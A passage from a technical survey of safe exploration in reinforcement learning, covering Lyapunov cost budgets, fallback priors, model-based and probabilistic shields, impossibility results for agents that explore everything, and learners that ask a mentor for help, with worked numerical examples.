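The method is hard to apply to complicated machines. Somebody has to supply a Lyapunov function, although for mechanical systems the physical energy is a good candidate. The computer then checks the condition on a grid of states, with an extra margin to cover the states between grid points. With 100 points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for a pendulum with two state variables and 100 trillion for a car with seven. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) adds that the method relies on somebody resetting the system by hand at every time step.

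### A cost limit at every state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used a Lyapunov function to control the total cost in a constrained MDP. Their method does not allow the remaining budget for harm to rise. The learner starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost *c*₀ is within the cap *d*. The simplest version divides the slack *d* − *c*₀ evenly over the steps of an episode.

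Suppose the courier's careful policy costs 5, the cap is 25, and the careful policy takes 10 steps on average. The slack is then 2 per step. The budget *b*(*s*) in a state is the cost the careful policy would still incur from there, plus 2 for every step it would still take. At the start this is 5 + 20 = 25, which equals the cap. The learner may choose any action that satisfies

*c*(*s*) + average of *b*(*s*′) ≤ *b*(*s*),

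where *c*(*s*) is the cost in the current state and *s*′ is the next state. Halfway through a delivery, suppose the careful policy would take 4 more steps and incur a further cost of 2, so the budget is 2 + 8 = 10. If the current state costs 0.5, the learner may take any action that leads to states with an average budget of up to 9.5. The careful action leads to an average of 7.5, so the learner has some freedom to try a faster route.

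If every action satisfies the condition, the expected cost of the episode can't exceed the initial budget. The learner can also switch to the careful baseline policy at any moment and stay within the remaining budget. The proof requires the baseline's exact future cost, but a learner has to estimate it.

Ordinary dynamic programming can solve the problem when each state has its own limit, which it could not do with a single cap on the total. The method may exclude the best policy, though. Chow and colleagues prove that the best policy remains available if the baseline is close enough to it, but checking this requires estimating how far apart the two are. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that their algorithms are also hard to extend to continuous actions such as steering angles. Like any cap on expected cost, the budget limits only the average,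 so it permits a rare catastrophe.

### Falling back on a policy from a simulator

Engineers often have a cautious policy before a robot makes its first real move, trained in a simulator or on old data. Wendl and colleagues use such a policy, which they call a prior, both as a fallback and as a starting point for learning. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of the environment and also keeps track of how unsure the model is. Before each action, it adds two numbers:

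- the cost incurred so far in the episode
- a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes the proposed action and then follows the prior.

If the sum of the cost so far and the pessimistic estimate of future cost is below the cap, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over. Suppose the cap is 25, the cost so far is 8, and later costs count in full. The learner can take an action with a pessimistic future cost of 15, for a total of 23, but not one with 19, for a total of 27. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty for every step on which the model is uncertain. The override works much like a shield, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, but SOOPER also trains the learner to trigger it less often. When the learner practises in its model, the episode ends as soon as the prior would take over, and the learner receives a cautious estimate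 of the reward the prior would go on to earn. The learner therefore looks for routes that earn more than the prior without triggering the override.

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the cap in every episode. The regret over *N* episodes is at most of order Γ^{7/2}√*N*, where Γ measures how much the learner could find out about the environment. This bound is sublinear if Γ grows slowly enough. The proof makes a strong assumption about the prior: from every state, including those only the learner would visit, its expected future cost must be no higher than that of the best permitted policy.

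SOOPER drove a remote-controlled race car, which receives 60 commands per second, to a goal behind three tyres. Starting with a prior from a simulator, the car ended with about twice the prior's reward across five random seeds and kept average costs within the cap throughout. It also improved safely when the prior came from about ten minutes of recorded driving. In a simulated navigation task, using a simple braking rule as the fallback also kept costs within the cap, but the learner improved more slowly than with a prior that included some knowledge of the task.

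### Testing a policy in many possible worlds

A penalty for uncertainty can make a learner more cautious than necessary. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a set of possible environments from a Gaussian process and require a policy to be safe in all of them. As data come in, the algorithm trims each sampled model to fit the current confidence intervals. Before every episode, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost is at most *d* − Δ in every sample. The margin Δ allows for the difference between the real environment and the closest sample.

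The safety theorem depends on at least one sample being close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues show that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples is at least

log δ / log(1 − e^{−*n*(*B*²/2 + φ)}),

where *n* is the number of state variables, *B* is the bound on the RKHS norm, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. Every episode then satisfies the cap with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With *B* = 2, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,200 samples for two state variables and about 4 billion for seven. The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks.

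To explore, the algorithm also requires each policy to pass through states where the model's total uncertainty exceeds a set amount. If the most rewarding safe policy already does this, the rule changes nothing. If no safe policy can, the model's uncertainty is low enough everywhere the learner can safely reach, and exploration stops. The final policy is close to the best one the algorithm could reach from the initial policy through a continuous series of safe policies, but like SafeOpt, it can't reach safe policies that are separated from the initial one by unsafe ones.

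In simulations of a pendulum and of a pole on a moving cart, the algorithm stayed within the cap in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both tasks. These runs used a shortcut that the theorem does not cover, drawing a new sample at each time step. The version that the theorem does cover also stayed within the cap in a separate comparison.

Vignola and colleagues then used the same kind of race car as Wendl and colleagues. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks pretrained on 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving. Over 75 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, the car earned more reward than its initial policy and kept average costs within the cap. A version that used only the average prediction incurred higher costs. The cap allowed light contact with the tyres, so the experiment shows control over small collisions, not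 over damage that would end the run. They also state that the theorems for Gaussian processes do not cover the neural version.

### When the prediction of the return is wrong

All these methods use a model to predict the way back, and the model is least reliable in places the learner has not visited. A critic can therefore argue that checking the return only postpones the problem. If a rover's model overestimates how well the wheels grip sand, its predictions for the climb out of a crater will be as wrong as those for the drive in.

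Part of the answer is to treat model uncertainty as making a return less likely, and the experiments suggest that this matters a great deal. Planning with an averaged model left the simulated Mars rover stuck despite a nominal 98% chance of return, and led to violations in both of Vignola and colleagues' simulated tasks.

The way back can also pass mostly through familiar states. In SafeMDP, a new state is one step from the certified set, though returning may take more steps than getting there. The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues checks its condition one step at a time, so it never has to predict a long trajectory. A fallback policy derived from recorded driving is based on at least some real experience.

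This reply holds only if the real environment is among those the learner considers possible. A learner that gives no probability to loose sand will be confident and wrong about its chance of return, and five neural networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. Several of these methods also rely on resets to protect the learner. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both assume that someone puts the car back at the start after each episode, and both name learning without resets as an open problem. Rehearsal can expose some errors while they still do little harm, as when the novice pilot lands after every short hop, but it can't test the return from a place the learner hasn't entered.

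## Blocking dangerous actions: shields built from a model

Methods that keep a way back build the safety check into the learning algorithm. A shield is a separate program that sits between the learner and the machine and blocks every action that could lead to an unsafe state. The learner can then be any algorithm, even a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof of safety concerns only the shield.

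*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted this idea from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. If its model is correct, the shield guarantees that every trial is safe, starting with the first, and nobody has to reset the machine.

### Solving a game against the environment

An engineer builds a shield in four steps:

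1. Write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) requires a level to stay below 100 forever.
2. Describe the environment as a finite model. The model can leave out most details, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do that affects the rule.
3. Treat the model as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move it can. Find the winning region, the set of states from which the learner can obey the rule forever whatever the environment does.
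4. Allow an action only if every outcome the model permits lies in the winning region.

A computer finds the winning region by elimination. It starts with all states that satisfy the rule now and removes those where every action might lead out of the set. It repeats this until no such states remain.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in position for at least three seconds each time it opens or closes. The learner must learn to run the tank on as little energy as possible.

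Suppose the level is 95 litres and the learner wants to open the valve. One second later the level will be at most 97, so a check that looks one step ahead would allow it. But the valve must stay open for two more seconds, and by then the level could be 101. Counting in whole litres, elimination discovers the problem by working backwards:

- If the valve must stay open for one more second, levels of 98 and above are lost, because another 2 litres could fill the tank.
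- If it must stay open for two more seconds, levels of 96 and above are lost, because the level could be 98 a second later.
- Opening the valve at 94 or above could lead to one of these lost states, so the shield blocks it. At 93 it allows the valve to open, since the level can't pass 99 before the valve may close again.

At the other end, closing the valve at 3 litres could leave the tank empty three seconds later, so the shield allows closing only at 4 litres or above. A valve that has been open long enough must close at 98 litres, and one that has been closed long enough must open at 1 litre. Otherwise the learner decides. The full game has 602 states, and a computer built the shield in under a second.

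Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield always leaves the learner at least one action and never lets it break the rule. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action might lead to a violation whatever the learner did next.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions before each decision. A post-posed shield checks the action the learner chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works with a system whose policy no longer changes, and the system needs no information about the shield.

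With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what reward the learner receives for a blocked action. One option is a penalty. Another is the reward that the replacement action earned, but then the learner may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. Even penalties don't guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The choice of replacement action also affects performance. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that existing shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback controller. Their shield instead chooses by simulating the outcomes of the safe actions. In grid worlds, looking even a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path.

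In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shields often made learning faster. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned more quickly. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the learner's performance. But in a grid world with a moving opponent, most of the shielded learners settled on a longer route than necessary. The one that found the best route ranked three actions at each step, and the shield used the first safe one. It also received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

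### When every action carries some risk

If a gust of wind could bring down a drone whatever it does, no state is in the winning region and the shield can't allow anything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. They calculate an action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the learner takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if

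δ · (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 1%, the shield allows risks of up to 2%. If the learner is already in trouble and the safest action has a risk of 30%, the shield allows up to 60%.

Jansen and colleagues tested this on the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They limited the shield's horizon to ten steps because the probability of a violation over an unlimited period is often 1 whatever the player does, and because model errors build up as the horizon grows. The results cover 300 training games per maze.

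| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without shield | Average score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep the player from being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%. These gains are large for a learner that can start again, but the forklift still failed in 29% of runs.

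A stricter limit reduces violations but does not eliminate them. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a shielded agent on a slippery cliff above lava with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and a small number of violations remained. An agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

Jansen and colleagues' rule also puts no limit on total risk, because it checks each action separately. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two decisions followed by an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster. At each decision, the agent can move on safely or take a risky action that adds another 10% chance of disaster. Taking the risky action once raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it both times. An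 agent that takes it both times has a total risk of 27.1%.

### Whether a shield rules out the best policy

When a safety rule allows no risk of violation, a shield need not reduce the best reward the learner can achieve any more than the rule itself does. The environment and the shield together form another MDP, so an algorithm that finds the best policy in any MDP will find the best one the shield permits, provided the learner can observe the shield's state where that matters.

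When the rule allows some risk, Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. In a version of their example, a fair coin sends a robot left or right. On each side it can take a harmless action or a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of destruction is 50%. A robot that would take the fatal action on only one side is within the limit, but one that would take it on both is certain to be destroyed. If the robot goes left and chooses the fatal action, that choice doesn't reveal what it would have done on the right. A shield that allows the fatal action on both sides is therefore unsafe, and one that blocks it on either side interferes with a policy that meets the limit.

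Heck and colleagues' own shield allows only some of the safe policies. At first it allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it reviews the choices the learner proposed and adds a choice to the allowed set if even the worst policy it would then allow stays within the limit. The shield blocks every new risky choice the first time, and the order in which the learner proposes choices affects which ones the shield can add later.

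*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids the problem by making the learner commit in advance. The learner carries a risk budget, and with each action it assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets must not exceed the current one, and no state may get less than the lowest risk achievable from there. In the coin example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the toss, it can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse. If it arrives on the left with a budget of 1, it may take the fatal action, because it has already given up that option on the right. If the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy under this shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit.

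The shield slows learning because the agent has to manage a risk budget while it learns the task. In one test, an agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid with at most a 1% chance of falling into lava, although 4% of its moves went in a random direction. An unshielded agent almost immediately settled on the direct route, which was too risky. The shielded agent took much longer to find the safer route over the bridge, but it stayed within the limit throughout training and ended with nearly the maximum reward. It also outperformed CPO and PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on every task.

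### What the model and the rule must cover

All these guarantees depend on a model that includes every danger. If a faulty pipe let 3 litres per second into the water tank, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102. The proof does not cover this case because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. The game therefore counts any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the learner.

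The rule also has to cover every harm. The tank's rule mentions only overflowing, running dry and wear on the valve. If a nearly empty tank uses less energy, the learner may leave a household short of hot water without breaking the rule.

Defenders of shielding reply that only the part of the environment that affects safety needs a model. The tank's shield requires limits on the flow of water but no information about the heater. For one PAC-MAN maze, leaving out the dots shrinks the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². This is a good answer to the worry that realistic models are too large to analyse, but it helps less when the dangerous part of the environment is unknown. Jansen and colleagues still had to know how ghosts move, which they learned by watching ghosts in small mazes, where being caught does no harm. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a shield unavoidably needs at least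 an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

### Shields learned from data

When the model is unknown, a computer can estimate it from samples. The simplest way is to count how often each action led to each outcome and treat these frequencies as the true probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that shields built this way often broke the safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate. Their method computes an interval for each probability and builds a shield that is safe for the worst values in these intervals. At a 95% confidence level, there is at least a 95% chance that the intervals contain all the true probabilities, and if they do, every policy the shield allows meets the risk limit.

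The intervals narrow slowly. If an action does no harm in 10 samples, a single 95% interval of this type still allows a chance of harm as high as 31%. The upper limit falls to 3.6% after 100 harmless samples and to about 0.02% after 20,000. A real shield needs wider intervals, because all of them have to be correct at once.

No number of samples can prove that an outcome is impossible. The method therefore needs either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur. Suppose this minimum is 1%. If an action leads to the same state about 370 times in a row, a single 95% interval rules out any other outcome. But if the action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the assumption is false, and there is a 69% chance that no disaster will occur in 370 samples.

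In tests on three simulated tasks, each in two versions, the robust shields met the safety threshold whenever there were enough samples to build them. With more samples, rewards came close to those achieved with a shield built from the true model. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, too few to check a small risk limit, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the experiments. The samples came from a simulator, which let the researchers try every action in every state as often as they liked. Collecting them on a real machine would require taking the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to prevent.

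*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that is updated while the agent learns. It assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. In their example, an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield blocks the action, but if it blocks too much, the agent can't gather the data that would narrow this range. An optimistic shield allows the action, but the risk may be as high as 30%.

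Other researchers do without a complete model and train a critic, a network that predicts future risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) uses one to estimate whether a manoeuvre of several steps will end safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking one step at a time, with equal task performance. In *ProSh* (2025), the safety guarantee depends on the critic's error, which shrinks as data accumulate. *RECREG* (2026) builds its shield from a backup policy that it learns during training, and the shield can let unsafe actions through early on.

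## Leaving the dangerous trials to a mentor: impossibility proofs and asking for help

A shield needs a model of the danger, and SafeOpt needs a seed set and a correct assumption about smoothness. Some researchers conclude that a learner without such knowledge should not explore at all, but should act alone only where it knows enough and leave unknown and possibly fatal actions to someone who understands them. Michael Cohen, who worked on the best-known impossibility proof behind this view, wrote in an online post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen advises having a person or some other trusted party explore instead.

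*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a practical reason for asking for help. If people can already do a task, somebody knows how to avoid the fatal mistakes. Much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down as a formula, which makes it hard to get into a machine, but a learner that can ask for help doesn't need the formula.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

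Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that must eventually act optimally in every computable environment, that is, every one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These environments may change over time, contain traps and never repeat a state. As in earlier work on asymptotic optimality, the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, but even this weak requirement is dangerous.

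The proof rests on one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's prospects never come arbitrarily close to maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, if a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognize it, the agent will carry out every computable plan of any fixed length in that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose a robot keeps returning to the edge of a cliff but never steps off. Now suppose a second world is identical to the real one until the robot steps off, after which it receives maximum reward forever. The robot has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds, so it never steps off in the second world either. There, the best policy at the edge is worth the maximum, while the robot's policy stays worth less. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't optimal in every computable environment. The same argument works if the robot steps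 off five times and then stops, because in some computable world the sixth step brings maximum reward forever.

If each attempt at some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%. The robot will eventually be destroyed, with probability 1, unless it stops getting opportunities to try the plan. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it no longer gets recognizable opportunities with some fixed chance of destroying it. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a huge amount of ability if it lost every means of destroying itself.

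The theorem holds for any event, so it doesn't depend on how one defines destruction. A similar result covers agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. The theorem needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent already certain of maximum reward has no reason to explore. But the three best-known asymptotically optimal agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, try everything even when the assumption fails.

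As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether jumping from high enough would turn into flying. It seemed very unlikely, and testing it was out of the question, but never testing it might have meant missing something wonderful for life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, because it could not leave that possibility untested.

### Three objections to the theorem

Readers of Cohen's post asked why the lesson wasn't to choose a different goal. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, its initial beliefs about which world it is in, and maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs. It can decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the switch never happens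 and a 25% chance that it already has. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If a try at step 100 also gives no reward, the agent becomes 99% sure that the action never will. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up on the action for good, even though it may miss a better reward.

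Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Bayes-optimality therefore doesn't ensure a sensible balance between learning and staying safe, and a mentor could help a Bayesian agent too.

Another reader objected that people rule out most computable worlds before they start, since they know that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow and don't need to keep checking. Cohen answered that people are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Still, the reader's point limits where the theorem applies. SafeOpt avoids the theorem by ruling out every world in which a score changes faster than *L* allows, including worlds with a heaven just past the cliff edge. The theorem shows that a safe explorer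 must rule out some worlds in advance, which is a weaker conclusion than "don't explore".

A third reader asked what guarantee could replace optimality. Cohen had no good general answer and could suggest only a guarantee that an agent will eventually do at least as well as its mentor.

### Mentee and its pessimistic successor

To meet this standard, Cohen and colleagues built Mentee, a Bayesian agent that never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs or hands the decision to a mentor. The probability that it hands over the decision depends on how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's habits from watching the mentor for various lengths of time.

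Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't go on learning a fixed amount from its mentor forever. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. By then Mentee can accurately predict the results of following the mentor's policy. If its own policy kept earning less than the mentor's, it would detect this and switch. Its performance therefore ends up at least as good as the mentor's.

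The experiments placed Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid with hidden reward dispensers and traps that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over about 7% of its decisions to the mentor.

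These guarantees make only Mentee's exploration safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it takes whatever action looks best, and if it has generalized badly from what it has seen, that action could destroy it.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this gap by making the agent assume the worst. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest value across those models is highest. As an invented example, suppose it gives three models probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A familiar route is worth 0.5 in all three models, while a new shortcut is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0. With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models, in which the shortcut is worth at least 0.8, and takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, it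 considers all three and keeps to the familiar route.

An agent this cautious would never discover anything on its own, so it also has a mentor. It hands control to the mentor when its rough estimate of the reward the mentor would earn exceeds its worst-case estimate of its own reward by at least a randomly chosen margin. As with Mentee, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

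The main safety result is that, for any event in a chosen complexity class and with a suitable set of models, the designer can set β high enough that the agent very probably never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. Unusually for this field, nobody has to define the event in advance. The method is computationally demanding because the agent has to update its beliefs over a possibly infinite set of world-models, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim that this is practical in general.

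### Delegating to a safe but mediocre adviser

Kosoy obtained a regret bound, which limits the total loss, not just the loss in the distant future. The bound applies to a simpler setting, an MDP with finitely many states and actions and no resets. At each step the learner can either act or delegate to an adviser and observe the adviser's action.

The adviser must be what Kosoy calls ε-sane. It never takes an action that reduces the best long-run reward still attainable, and in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than ε. Such an adviser can be quite bad at the task. If no action is dangerous, an adviser who acts at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε.

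The learner also needs a list of *N* hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check whether the adviser might take that action here under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the learner takes it. Otherwise the learner delegates.
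3. Update beliefs after every step, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

Suppose a robot wants to take the stairs. Under one hypothesis the adviser sometimes takes them, and under another it never does, so the robot delegates. If the adviser takes the stairs, the second hypothesis is false, and if it takes the lift, the first becomes less likely. Each delegation therefore removes, on average, uncertainty of order ηε. The robot starts with ln *N* of uncertainty, so it delegates on the order of ln *N*/(ηε) times.

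A smaller η makes the learner less likely to discard the true hypothesis but raises the limit on delegations. The probability of discarding it is at most about η*N*, and a learner that has done so may treat a fatal action as safe. With 100 hypotheses, keeping that probability to 1% requires η = 0.0001. If ε = 0.1, the limit on delegations is then about 460,000, ignoring constants.

With discount factor γ, the learner in effect plans 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Kosoy proved that, with suitable settings, its regret, as a share of the maximum possible reward, is at most of order (1 − γ)^{1/4}, and it delegates at most of order (1 − γ)^{−1/4} times. At a horizon of 100 million steps, these expressions give a regret of 1% and 100 delegations. But both bounds also grow with *N*^{3/2}, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, and the regret bound doesn't fall below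 100% until the horizon exceeds a trillion steps.

Unlike Mentee's guarantee, this one compares the learner with the best possible policy, even if the adviser is mediocre. To do this, it assumes that a short list of hypotheses includes the true one, and such lists are rarely available outside toy problems.

### The product of survival chances

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues do without a list of possible worlds. On each step, the learner sees an input *x*, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. Write μ_t for the probability that step *t* passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The probability of surviving the whole run is then the product

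μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T,

and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The goal is for this regret to approach zero as *T*, the number of steps, grows.

The learner never sees these probabilities, because in real life one finds out only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns solely from the mentor's answers. To apply an answer beyond the input it was given for, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalization. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, then

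|μ_t(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ_t(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖.

Under this assumption, taking the action the mentor chose for a similar input is almost as safe as taking the action the mentor would choose now. A Lipschitz condition on the reward, by contrast, compares the same action in two situations. In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on two X-rays, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would hold only for a description of the scans that placed the two spots far apart. The learner can work without being given *L* or the description, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

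### Too few questions make catastrophe nearly certain

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that worst-case regret still approaches 1 if the number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. In that worst case, the learner is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the possible inputs, the numbers from 0 to 1, into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next. The risk of the risky action is zero at the borders of a section and rises towards the middle as fast as *L* allows.

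With a million steps, 10,000 sections, *L* = 1 and 1,000 questions, the learner asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average and at most 1 in 20,000, but the learner's chance of surviving the whole run is only about 1 in 77,000.

The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. With too few sections, such as 1,000, the learner could ask once in each. With too many, such as a million, each wrong guess would be so close to harmless that even a learner that was always wrong would have about a 78% chance of survival. The result holds even if the learner knows *L* and all the inputs in advance.

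### When a few questions are enough

The mentor's policy in that proof can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues show that the learner can succeed if the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Either of two conditions is sufficient.

The first condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible it is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every combination of answers. In the class of rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance", some rules brake at any given distance and others drive on. But no rule brakes at 50 metres and drives on at 20, so the VC dimension is 1. This condition also requires the inputs to be spread out, so that no small set of inputs is too likely.

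The second condition lets an adversary choose every input but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Even the braking rules don't meet this requirement, because an adversary can always choose another distance between the longest known to require braking and the shortest known not to.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It follows a policy drawn according to these weights and occasionally asks a question at random to keep them up to date. Before acting, it also checks how far the current input is from the nearest earlier one for which the mentor chose the same action, and asks for help if the distance is too large. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. With *n* numbers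 describing each input, regret falls as *T*^{−1/(2*n*+1)}, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question also goes to zero.

### Earning reward where some states have no exit

That result concerns only survival, and a learner could survive while achieving nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) extends it to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret there is the total reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting state minus the learner's total. If the learner falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the lost reward adds to regret on every later step.

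The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. Plaut and colleagues start with a standard prediction algorithm that receives the right answer after every step.

1. The learner asks on only *k* of the *T* steps on average, chosen at random, and runs the algorithm on those. This multiplies the limit on mistakes by *T*/*k*.
2. The learner asks for help whenever no earlier question with the same answer lies within a distance ε of the current state. Each remaining mistake then adds at most *L*ε to the risk of catastrophe.
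3. The learner changes nothing. An algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the sense of the second step also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The third reduction works because the learner never uses rewards or observed risks, so its safety guarantee holds for every possible definition of danger. Danger can therefore be defined as any change in where the learner is likely to end up, compared with following the mentor. If these changes total at most *R*, the learner loses at most roughly *R* times the length of the run, since it loses at most 1 per step by being in the wrong place.

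Suppose a single number describes the state, *L* is 1, and an adversary can force at most 5 mistakes on the standard algorithm. With 100 million steps, the recommended settings are *k* = 1 million and ε = 1/10,000. The first reduction allows 500 mistakes. After the second, those mistakes add at most 500/10,000 = 5% to the risk. After the third, the learner loses at most about 5 million in reward, an average of 0.05 per step. If the states lie between 0 and 1, the distance check adds only tens of thousands of questions, so the learner still asks on about 1% of steps.

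### The price of dimension

Most real situations take more than one number to describe. When they take *n* numbers, the learner's regret and its number of questions both grow as *T*^{(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)}, so their averages per step shrink only as *T*^{−1/(2*n*+2)}. To halve these averages, the learner needs 2^{2*n*+2} times as many steps.

| Numbers describing the state (*n*) | Factor by which *T* must grow to halve average regret |
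|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 64 |
| 5 | 4,096 |
| 10 | 4,194,304 |

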